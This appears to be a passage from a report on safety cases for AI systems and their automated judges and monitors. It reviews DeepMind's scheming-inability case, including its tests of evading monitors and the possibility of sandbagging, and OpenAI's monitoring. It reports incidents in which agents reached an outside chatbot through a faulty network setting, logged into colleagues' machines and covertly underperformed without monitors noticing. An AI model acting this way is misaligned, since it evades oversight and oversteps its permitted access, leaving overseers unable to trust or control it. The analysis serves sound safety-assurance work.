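None of this helps when both agents miss the bleomycin. The chance of that depends on how much their errors overlap, as with paired checking tools in aviation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models even when both were wrong, especially between accurate models and between models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

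These figures cover choosing the same wrong answer, not overlooking the same line in a record, so they do not give a rate for the hospital. But if both agents run on one model and differ only in their instructions, their errors could overlap heavily.

Clegg and colleagues say that the only way so far to check for an omission is to compare the output with the source by hand. Where omissions are likely, they want the safety case to show that an omission would not contribute to a known hazard. This is hard to argue when the omitted item is bleomycin, unless someone else reliably checks for it.

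Giving the adjudicator the full record would help, but probably not enough. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges on notes of medical consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error and counted how often a judge scored the flawed note lower, so guessing would give 50%. Across eight judge designs, judges did so 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, even though they could read the full transcript. Rewording the prompt and taking votes did not produce usable detection of missing facts.

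Fox and colleagues suggest that a missing fact gives the judge no text to examine. They got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one, but this method still missed more than 60% of the flawed notes. One version found 24.6% of them, with false alarms on 2.7% of sound notes, and another found 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%.

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from the hospital record and learns from clinicians' past summaries which facts matter. It ranks every sentence in a patient's notes by how likely a clinician would be to include its content in a summary. A language model then checks whether the new summary covers the 100 highest-ranked sentences. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked omissions for each of 25 hospital stays. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6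 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a system that used a language model to judge importance.

Those figures do not show how many omissions the system failed to find. It could overlook bleomycin because the researchers gave it only the notes from the current stay, and the chemotherapy may have been years earlier. It also learns what clinicians usually include, so it may rank old treatments low if clinicians often leave them out.

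For a known hazard, a much simpler check may work better. A program could search the whole record and the hospital's chemotherapy prescriptions for bleomycin, its brand names and the drug combinations that contain it, and send every match to an anaesthetist. It would raise some false alarms, such as flagging a patient who declined the drug, and it would miss unrecorded treatment at another hospital. But its misses would have little to do with how the agents read the record, and the check would not depend on the agents agreeing.

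The hospital also needs to supplement the review trigger, because when the agents all miss the same risk, the score is high and no review follows. Checking a random sample of high-scoring cases would reveal common omissions but would include few bleomycin cases, since few surgical patients have had the drug. The hospital could use prescription records to find past patients who had it and run their records through the whole system, including the agents, the adjudicator and any search program. If it tested 59 such patients and the final assessment warned about bleomycin every time, the hospital could claim with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 5% of similar cases.

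## Google DeepMind's scheming safety case and how outside reviewers weighed it

Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. The hospital could test its system on patients known to have had bleomycin, but a developer who wants to show that a model cannot scheme has no set of models known to be able to do so. In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the abilities that harmful scheming requires. Outside reviewers concluded in April 2026 that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to claims about the tests themselves, but only weak support to claims about the model in real use.

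### The inability argument

The safety case forms part of DeepMind's paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). It covers internal deployment, where the company's own staff use the model, and the main worry is that the model might sabotage code, research or decisions. The top claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". DeepMind supports it with two premises:

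- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
- The model lacks at least one of these.

If *H* stands for severe harm, *S* for sufficient stealth and *A* for sufficient awareness, the argument is

H → (S and A)

not S, or not A

therefore not H

The logic is valid, so any dispute has to be about the premises. DeepMind also doesn't have to prove that the model's goals are good, which would be much harder.

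Stealth here means acting without overseers noticing. DeepMind divides situational awareness into three parts: knowing facts about language models and the setting in which the model runs, using those facts to get something done, and seeking out new facts.

DeepMind justifies the high bar for stealth by comparing the model to employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same. DeepMind also applied the case to the model's immediate successors, but only for four months.

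### Sixteen tests

DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. The stealth tests cover skills such as acting without leaving traces, getting past an automatic monitor and influencing a person's decision unnoticed. In the awareness tests, the model works as an agent on a Linux computer. In nine of the 11, it must notice that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involve a broken tool and some log files.

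The awareness tests look for actions such as a changed file, which a program can detect without judging meaning. The stealth tests need other evaluators. One relies on a monitor that may not catch the model. Another relies on people, and the models DeepMind tested swayed their decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. DeepMind also compared the model's stealth scores with human baselines, which it acknowledged were few and noisy.

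Even with a perfect scorer, results can vary because the tested model may fail a task on one attempt and complete it on the next. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, and it takes 59 attempts to bring the chance of seeing no success below 5%. DeepMind set a threshold pass rate for the awareness tests, and the reviewers object that the choice was arbitrary. The right threshold depends on how the company uses the model. A model that staff use all day gets thousands of attempts, so even a 1% success rate could produce many successes, although a failed attempt might alert its overseers.

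### Assurance 2.0

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) published the review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people worked on it for about a day a week over three months. They followed Assurance 2.0, the method that Robin Bloomfield, one of the six, and John Rushby built on the CAE notation.

Assurance 2.0 is stricter than GSN, whose standard describes safety arguments as generally inductive. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, want each claim to follow deductively from the claims beneath it. They think a step in which the lower claims only "strongly suggest" the higher one is either a fallacy or missing a claim.

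A deductive argument can still use statistical evidence from a judge whose answers vary, if the author puts the uncertainty into the claim. For example, "We have 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of answers are harmful" can follow from a count of flags, a random sample, the judge's error rates and a theory of sampling, although "The chatbot is safe" does not follow from any number of test results.

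#### From something measured to something useful

Evidence enters the argument in two steps, much as SCSC recommends for GSN. It first supports a claim about something measured, such as "the judge flagged 8 of 2,000 answers". The author then infers a claim about something useful, such as "fewer than 1% of answers are harmful". The author has to justify this inference with a theory and state the conditions under which the theory applies, for example that the judge's error rates are the same on these answers as on the calibration set.

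DeepMind measured that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the tasks it was given, but the useful claim for a safety case is that the model lacks the ability to scheme harmfully. The reviewers complain that DeepMind attached its evidence directly to claims without arguing how the evidence supports them.

#### The search for defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or a step in the argument. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak or has a gap, while a rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Authors and reviewers are supposed to look for both kinds and record what they find. A separate team may also write a countercase arguing for the opposite conclusion.

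*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives the example of an analyst who argues that a system is reliable because it "passed *N* tests". But almost any system will eventually pass *N* tests if failures do not count, so the analyst changes the claim to *N* successes in a row with no other failures. A developer who reruns an LLM judge until it returns a clean result and reports only that result makes the analyst's original mistake.

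The search for doubts stops when the team is confident that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, sort the doubts that remain by risk. The developer must remove or reduce any doubt whose risk is above an agreed threshold. Smaller doubts are acceptable if there are few enough. For instance, ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks code might be tolerable, but a hundred would not be.

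Bloomfield and Rushby proposed the method partly in response to autonomous systems that rely on machine learning. But in their 2024 paper, which deals mainly with conventional systems such as flight controls, they require an almost complete understanding of how a system works. No developer understands a large language model that well, so most AI safety cases would probably not meet this standard now.

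### How much "no failure found" is worth

It is not enough for evidence to fit a claim, because it may fit the opposite claim equally well. Confirmation measures express how well the evidence separates the two. Bloomfield and Rushby use one that I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing. For a claim *C* and evidence *E*, it is

Good's measure = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

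Here P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, also give a measure named after the economist John Maynard Keynes, which compares the probability of the claim after and before the evidence:

Keynes's measure = log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

Both measures are zero if the evidence makes no difference. With logarithms to base 10, a score of 1 on Good's measure means that the evidence is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

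Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot is either safe, with one harmful answer in 1,000, or unsafe, with one in 100, and that both are equally likely at the start. A judge grades 300 answers and pharmacists check every flag, so false alarms do not count. The evidence is that they confirm no failure. Its likelihood depends on the share of harmful answers that the judge catches:

| Share of harmful answers caught | P(no failure found), if safe | P(no failure found), if unsafe | Good's measure | Keynes's measure | Probability of "safe" afterwards |
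|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76% | 6.6% | 1.06 | 0.26 | 92% |
| 50% | 86% | 22% | 0.59 | 0.20 | 79% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The judge that catches half of the harmful answers may be so noisy that its verdict on each one is no better than a coin flip. Its clean result is still evidence of safety, because a safe chatbot is almost four times as likely as an unsafe one to produce it. The judge in the last row passes every answer, so it would give the same verdicts on every rerun, but those verdicts don't help show whether the chatbot is safe.

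Keynes's measure also depends on how sure the pharmacy already was that the chatbot was safe. If the pharmacy was already 95% sure, the first judge's clean result would score only 0.02 on Keynes's measure, but still 1.06 on Good's.

A high final probability can make weak evidence look strong. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with invented numbers in which an unreliable test oracle passes a correct system 98.53% of the time and an incorrect one 33.07% of the time. Their assumptions imply a probability of about 98.5% that the system is correct before any test, and a pass raises it only to 99.49%. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore first use a confirmation measure to decide whether the evidence is worth having, and only then use the final probability as their confidence in the claim.

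Evidence can also carry no weight because it concerns the wrong thing. In another of their examples, engineers have validated a test oracle extensively, but on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since, the old results, however consistent, are no evidence of how the oracle handles the changed requirements.

### How the reviewers reached their grades

Two of the six reviewers graded how well DeepMind's test results supported each claim, using five grades from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They asked whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They also considered how well the tasks represented the ability in question, how firmly the results showed poor performance, and how far the findings would carry over to real use.

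| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming needs | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tasks | Moderate |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

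The reviewers published no numbers. They considered the likelihoods too subjective and the tests too similar to each other. They mainly doubted whether the results would carry over, and adding up scores would not settle that.

The grades drop to "weak" because failure on the tests has other possible explanations. A model might be aware of its situation but handle tools badly or give up too soon. It might lack an ability in a single session but gain it in real use, where it has memory, more tools and information supplied by staff. It might also be sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). DeepMind listed sandbagging as a limitation, but the reviewers found no argument that ruled it out.

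More trials would not remove these doubts. Suppose there is an even chance that a capable model would fail every time for one of these reasons, and otherwise it would succeed on 80% of attempts. A model without the ability always fails. One failure is 1.67 times as likely from the incapable model as from the capable one, and ten failures in a row are almost twice as likely. The ratio can never exceed two, however many trials DeepMind runs, and a sandbagging model's results would also be highly repeatable.

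The 11 awareness tests also provide less evidence than 11 distinct tests would, because nine are so alike that the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. Similarly, repeated inspections of one crack provide less evidence than the same number of independent inspections.

The reviewers give much weight to only two of the five stealth tests, the one about leaving no traces and the one about getting past a monitor. They are less consistent about two others, which test persuasion and responses to oversight, treating the results as nearly neutral in one appendix and as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim in another.

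The grades also come from evaluators whose answers can vary. Another pair of reviewers might have graded differently, and the team reports no check of this. They found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence closely, but "the outputs were not directly useful". The reasons behind the grades are probably more useful to a reader than the labels "moderate" and "weak".

### Objections to the premises, and DeepMind's part in the review

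The reviewers also dispute the premise that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. They cite the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and the software error that sent millions of unintended orders and lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. In both cases, access to a powerful system and a failure of ordinary controls were enough to cause the harm, and nobody needed to hide anything.

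CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital, whose loss was well below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. The reviewers set their own threshold because DeepMind had not defined severe harm. Both cases were accidents, so they show that ordinary oversight can let a disastrous change through, but a saboteur would have to make such a change deliberately, and perhaps more than once, without arousing suspicion.

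Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the top claim. DeepMind's text is about harm through scheming, but the claim in its diagram covers any severe harm from a misaligned model. The reviewers describe ways a model could do great damage without stealth or awareness, for example because an engineer gave it far too much access. These cases refute the claim as written, but many would no longer apply if DeepMind limited it to scheming.

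In all, the reviewers list 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. DeepMind considered its case good enough for the near future despite these doubts. The reviewers reply that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

The reviewers may have applied a harsher standard than DeepMind intended. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or meant it as research, and they judged it as support for a deployment decision. They also deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's own bias. Even so, they praise the case as unusually explicit for a public justification for deploying a frontier model, and attribute its gaps to the state of the field.

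DeepMind took little part in the review. It clarified the top claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers report no reply to their criticisms and describe their work as one round of what could be a longer exchange.

### The dispute over putting numbers on confidence

The reviewers expressed their confidence in words rather than numbers, and safety engineers have argued for years about which is better. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 ways of calculating confidence in a safety argument. Where a technique came with a worked example, they tried to reproduce it, then changed the inputs and looked for implausible results.

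The researchers found such results for nine of the 12. The other three did not clearly pass, because two had no example the researchers could reproduce and the third had an unsuitable one. With one technique, cutting confidence in the list of hazards from 85% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Other techniques let strong evidence about many hazards mask missing evidence about one.

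Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any of the techniques for quantifying confidence worked. The best evidence was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. They want controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone relies on a confidence figure to release a critical system, though they do not rule out quantifying confidence.

#### Logic first, probability second

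Bloomfield and Rushby accept many of these counterexamples but think the techniques fail because they combine two tasks. In Assurance 2.0, people first decide whether the argument is logically sound and deal with its defeaters, and they calculate probabilities only afterward, so a hazard list that inspires 0.01% confidence would never reach the calculation.

This defence works well for extreme cases, but it relies heavily on the reviewers' judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their formulas are not very sensitive to one weak claim among many. If 19 claims have 95% confidence and one has 10%, the average is still 91%. Any competent reviewer would reject the claim at 10%, but might accept one at 70% as "true", and the average would then hide that claim's weakness.

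The result also depends heavily on how the claims relate to each other. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with three claims at 90%, 85% and 80%. If the argument needs all three, confidence in the conclusion is 61% when they are independent, and could be as low as 55% when their dependence is unknown. If each claim supports the conclusion in a different way and the doubts about them are independent, confidence is 99.7%. A developer with three LLM judges may not be able to claim that last figure, because judges often share errors. If the doubts overlap completely, confidence is only 90%.

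In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, extra evidence lowers confidence. Testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and a separate analysis gives 90%. Together they give 99.5% if they are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent, and get 89.5%, which is less than testing gave by itself. The formula in effect gives no credit if the methods overlap, even though the test results would still be evidence.

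#### The cyber misuse case

Barrett led an earlier project with Fox and colleagues that tried these calculations on an AI safety case. They applied an older version of Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas to a small part of a published template for arguing that a model would not give cyberattackers dangerous help. Even with only seven components, 95% confidence in that part required about 99.3% confidence in each. They doubted that anyone could justify such figures for judgments about future events. They also tried using language models instead of the experts who usually estimate such probabilities.

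One of their examples is a promise to take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer has to detect a new kind of attack within a day, revise the safety case within five days and take the system offline within another day. The estimated chances of meeting these deadlines were 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying them gives about 22%, while the most cautious formula gives zero. Bloomfield and Rushby later argued that multiplication is exactly right here because each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

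The 22% deserves little trust, but the calculation is still useful because it shows that the promise is weak under any reasonable formula and that detection is the weakest step. Raising detection to 90% would almost double the total, to 41%. This fits the study's overall finding that credible numbers are hard to get but that trying to produce them can improve a safety case.

#### Where numbers help

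Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using numbers to compare arguments, find weak spots and decide where more work is worthwhile, but not to decide whether a system is safe. According to *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0*, the main use of such numbers is for less critical systems, where developers trade some assurance for less effort. Systems whose scheming could cause severe harm are highly critical, so even people who defend using numbers would give numbers only a small role there.

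Verbal ratings of confidence can also be misread. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. A company's board could just as easily misread "moderate confirmation."

Another option is to count how many defeaters have been resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes a score written *x*|*y*, meaning the author has resolved *x* of the *y* known doubts. If DeepMind resolved 15 of the reviewers' 20 defeaters, its case would score 15|20. The score would not show whether sandbagging was among the remaining five, and a team could improve it by listing trivial doubts and answering them.

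Graydon and Holloway's objections apply most strongly to probabilities that experts supply by judgement and then combine by formula. They apply less to the pharmacy, because its pharmacists can measure how often the judge misses a harmful answer and so estimate how likely an unsafe chatbot is to get a clean result. DeepMind would need the equivalent figure for scheming, which is how often a model that has the abilities would still fail the tests. It could estimate this roughly by training models to hide a known ability, running the same tests on them and counting how many the tests expose.

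## Developers' release decisions and proposed templates for AI safety cases

DeepMind's reviewers had a complete argument to criticise, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 announcements contain shorter claims about how well their models behave, supported partly by evidence from automated evaluators. At OpenAI, people still make the final decision about a release. One research proposal would have a program make that decision by comparing scores with fixed limits, which would make errors in the scores more dangerous.

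### OpenAI's monitors as evidence and as safeguards

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs. OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

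OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November and covers three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI combines four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. It does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm, so during research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Isolation matters less once staff use the model for real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code.

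OpenAI uses evaluators at two stages in this system. Before staff can use a model outside the sandbox, OpenAI tests how it behaves and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting round a security restriction, and others replay records of coding work to measure the model's general tendencies. A wrong verdict in these tests weakens the evidence for a release. Once the model is in use, classifiers and monitors assess its behaviour as it works, and a wrong verdict at this stage can allow harm to happen.

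The monitor's error rate also depends on the model it watches. OpenAI notes that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. The same monitor may therefore have a lower catch rate on a successor model than on the model it was tested on.

#### A claim about missed actions

OpenAI claims that its newer monitoring misses only minor misbehaviour. In July 2026, it reported rerunning a small set of internal situations in which a model had previously taken misaligned actions, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and the ones they missed were "all judged to be low-severity".

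The claim depends heavily on those severity verdicts. In one missed case, the model started a second coding session with a permissive option it did not need. In another, without a good reason, it logged in to other machines under its user's name and tried but failed to enter other employees' machines. Another grader might well consider the second case more serious. In its sentence, OpenAI does not say whether the grader was a person or a model, or how often two graders would agree.

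A further weakness is that the test used only situations in which somebody had already discovered the misbehaviour, so it could not include any kind that had gone unnoticed. It can show that the new safeguards are better than the old ones, but not what share of all misaligned actions they catch. OpenAI has since reported a large gap of this sort in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), where its monitors mostly missed a model's covert underperformance.

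An incident on 20 September shows more clearly how monitoring works in practice. An agent on a training task used a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took 2.5 hours to stop the job. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, so most of any delay will probably come from detecting the problem and deciding what to do.

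This success is very weak evidence about the monitor's catch rate. Even if OpenAI had planted one test case in advance and the monitor had caught it, the 95% lower limit on the catch rate would be only 5%. The actual incident is weaker evidence still, since it is known because the monitor caught it, and similar incidents that the monitor missed would not be in the record.

#### Other evidence, and who decides

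Besides using monitors, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out of the research environment, and outside organisations test its most capable models before release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as independent assessors of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that this pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers. These assessors would help a safety case most by planting known misbehaviour, without telling the monitoring team, and counting how much the monitors catch.

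Some claims hardly need a judge. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed its Astra model in the "Critical" category for cybersecurity, meaning that, with suitable tools and access, Astra can find new security flaws and work out attacks on many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. Engineers can confirm that an attack works by running it, and a modest number of successes is strong evidence that the ability exists. Wrongly placing a model in this category would also be fairly safe, because the classification leads to stronger safeguards. Claims that a model lacks an ability or rarely misbehaves are much harder to support, because a weak evaluator makes them look stronger.

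People make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its outdated safety rules, but the advisory group and the board committee kept their roles in the November account. Human decision-makers can discount a doubtful score only if they know how the evaluator reached it, and they cannot learn that from a phrase such as "low-severity".

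### Anthropic's comparison with an older model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said that an "automated alignment assessment" had found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. Misaligned behaviour here includes deceiving people and helping users with misuse. The announcement's paragraph on alignment does not name a judge, give its error rates or state how often it repeats its answer on the same case. It refers readers to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a full description of the assessment and other safety tests.

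"Similar" scores are weaker evidence that two models misbehave equally often if the judge is better at spotting misbehaviour in one than in the other. In a hypothetical example, a judge flags 2% of each model's conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. If it catches 80% of the older model's misbehaviour, that model's true rate is 1.9%. If the newer model is better at hiding what it does and the judge catches only 40%, its true rate is 3.8%, twice as high. Anthropic's judge may perform equally well on both models, but people would have to label conversations from each to find out.

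Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar, because the two are the same underlying model. That seems reasonable for the model's tendencies, but the products have different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, explains that the Fable version has extra safeguards against certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A result from Mythos probably overstates how often Fable helps with misuse in those fields. A safety case should state the inference from one product to the other as a separate claim, so that a reviewer can question it.

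Anthropic also corrected the June card two days after publication. One correction changed the effort setting at which Fable 5 had done best on a business simulation from "max" to "high". The error was harmless, but details of a test's configuration are easy to get wrong in a long report. A safety case needs the same details about its judge, and an error there could make the assessment impossible to repeat.

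### A template for systems with no agreed right answer

Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the University of Ottawa have tried to give such claims a common structure. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, build on the CAE notation. They classify the parts of a safety case and then offer templates for assembling them:

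| Part | Types |
|---|---|
| Claim | Assertion-based, constraint-based, capability-based |
| Argument | Demonstrative, comparative, causal or explanatory, risk-based, normative |
| Evidence | Empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal methods, operational or field data, model-based |

The types can overlap. The links between parts may use deduction, statistical reasoning or analogy, so the template allows a claim such as "fewer than 1% of answers are harmful". The pharmacy could present its judge's verdicts as empirical evidence, the pharmacists' labels as expert-driven evidence and customers' complaints as field data.

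One of the four recurring problems the templates address is evaluation without ground truth, where nobody can independently establish the right answer. Lee, Zhu and colleagues note that developers then tend to argue that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, which may never have been certified either. The researchers accept that this comparison weakens the deductive part of the argument.

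Their case study is an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government, so the safety case is itself about an evaluator. Suppose two officials each assess 100 bids and agree on 85 of them, and the AI system agrees with each official on 85. By that measure, the system seems no worse than the officials. But if every department uses it, its mistakes may count against the same kind of bidder each time, whereas officials' mistakes vary more from panel to panel. Perfect repeatability would make this harm worse, and the harm would not show up in the agreement rate.

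The template represents uncertainty about the right answer more clearly than uncertainty about the judge. Either can occur without the other. Pharmacists may all agree that an answer is dangerous while the judge passes it, or they may disagree about an answer that the judge grades the same way every time. Lee, Zhu and colleagues set quality criteria for evidence, including robustness, traceability and sufficiency, and a judge's record would fit under these. Results under several wordings are relevant to robustness, the saved configuration provides traceability, and error rates help to show whether the evidence is sufficient.

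They define evidence as an artefact that "establishes facts that can be trusted". By that definition, a judge's log is evidence of how many answers the judge flagged, but not of how many answers were harmful.

They also warn that a supplier may update the assessed system's language model outside the owner's control. A pharmacy that runs its own chatbot but uses a supplier's model to evaluate it would have the reverse problem, because the supplier could change the evaluator while the chatbot stayed the same.

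### An automatic release gate

Zhao goes further in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (AAAI conference, 2026) and automates the safety case. Developers who release new versions every week cannot rewrite a long document each time. In Zhao's framework, software attaches a machine-readable safety claim to each dataset, model or other component. The claim records the property measured, the method, the result, the conditions and a link to the logs. A digital fingerprint ties the claim to one exact version of the component. A program then combines the claims, compares them with the organisation's policy and returns "go" or "no go".

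Three kinds of rule combine the claims. A *propagation* rule updates a value when a component changes. For example, if a developer adds 2,000 documents that are 80% accurate to a chatbot's reference library of 8,000 that are 95% accurate, the library's accuracy becomes the weighted average, 92%. An *aggregation* rule combines parallel components, for example by giving two models that vote together the lower of their robustness scores. A *dependency* rule makes one claim valid only if another holds, so a good test score does not count if the training run did not finish properly.

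These rules can mislead if the developer applies them to evaluators or to changing use. If 80% of customers' questions concern the new documents, the library's average accuracy across questions is only 83%. Taking the lower score can also overstate performance. Suppose one judge catches 90% of harmful answers, another catches 80%, and the system blocks an answer only if both flag it. The lower score is 80%, but together the judges catch 72% if their misses are independent, and could catch as little as 70%.

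#### One distribution where two are needed

Zhao represents the AI system as a probability distribution, P(y | x), because the same input *x* can lead to different outputs *y*. A judge adds a second source of variation. The probability that an input leads to a flag is

P(flag | x) = Σ_y P(flag | x, y) × P(y | x)

The first factor on the right represents the judge and the second represents the system. Zhao's basic framework treats only the system as variable and stores each evaluator's result as a single value. Zhao acknowledges that the framework works best with evidence that is certain and quantifiable, and suggests that the value could later include a confidence interval. For subjective matters such as human values, the gate could also require a signed expert review.

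A confidence interval helps only if it covers the right errors. The table applies a minimum of 99% harmless answers to the pharmacy's 8 flags in 2,000.

| What the gate compares with 99% | Value | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's score | 99.60% | Go |
| 95% lower limit, allowing for the sample of answers | 99.28% | Go |
| The same limit, for a judge that catches half of harmful answers and raises no false alarms | 98.56% | No go |

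An interval of the second kind would look rigorous in the file and still let the chatbot through.

#### When the monitor changes

The gate also works after release. In Zhao's example, an automated fact-checker grades a sample of 1,000 of the chatbot's live answers. The error rate is 2% at first and 5% some weeks later. The policy requires a rate below 3%, so the program alerts the engineers. It also restores the previous version because the rate is above 4%.

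A change in the fact-checker is a more serious risk here than chance. If the long-run flag rate stayed at 2%, about one sample in 50 would reach the 3% limit, and a sample at 5% would be practically impossible. But suppose the fact-checker catches 90% of factual errors and at first wrongly flags 0.5% of correct answers. If an update raises its false alarms to 3.6%, the flag rate goes from 2% to 5% even though the chatbot is as accurate as before. Restoring the chatbot's old version would not help, because the same fact-checker would probably flag it too. The supplier's upgrade that cut MagicSchool's pass rate from 97% to 11% in a day would have triggered a gate like this.

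The opposite case is worse. If the chatbot's true error rate rises to 5% while an update cuts the share of errors that the fact-checker catches to 40%, the fact-checker flags 2.5% of answers. That is under the limit, so the higher error rate triggers no response.

To save time, the framework rechecks only the claims that a changed component affects. If a provider updates a hosted judge without notice, none of the developer's files change, so the update would not trigger a recheck. The developer could use Zhao's dependency rules to fix this, by treating the judge as a component and making every score depend on a current claim about the judge's error rates. The claim would expire after a set time, or as soon as the judge's verdicts on a control set changed. A person should probably approve any restart after the claim expires, since the program cannot determine by itself whether the system or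 the judge has changed.

### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that most of the frontier AI safety cases they examined concentrate on the decision to deploy. In these cases, a developer finishes a model, tests it, finds no serious problem and argues that it is safe. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the argument for its safety.

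They also note that AI researchers often cite the record of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power to justify using them for AI. If AI developers leave out the methods those industries use, that record gives their safety cases little support.

The main omission they find is the risk assessment that should support the argument. Established practice starts with hazards, meaning potential sources of harm. The developer removes each hazard where possible, reduces the risk of the rest, and records what remains. A named "risk owner" then accepts the remaining risk or pays for further measures. A hazard log tracks this work from the first design until the system's retirement. Without it, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms an earlier decision.

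This is relevant to OpenAI's monitors. The pharmacy's judge only counts harmful answers after the event, so its mistakes can hide a hazard but cannot directly harm anyone. A monitor that has to stop an agent is part of the protection, so its misses belong in the hazard log with an owner and a limit. By this standard, "all judged to be low-severity" is incomplete, because a risk owner would also need to know how many misses to expect and who has accepted them.

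Feakins and colleagues recommend deciding how much risk to accept by the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a developer may stop adding safety measures when the cost of a further one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The pharmacy could not reasonably skip labelling answers, because the work would take pharmacists only a few days and could prevent a child from being poisoned.

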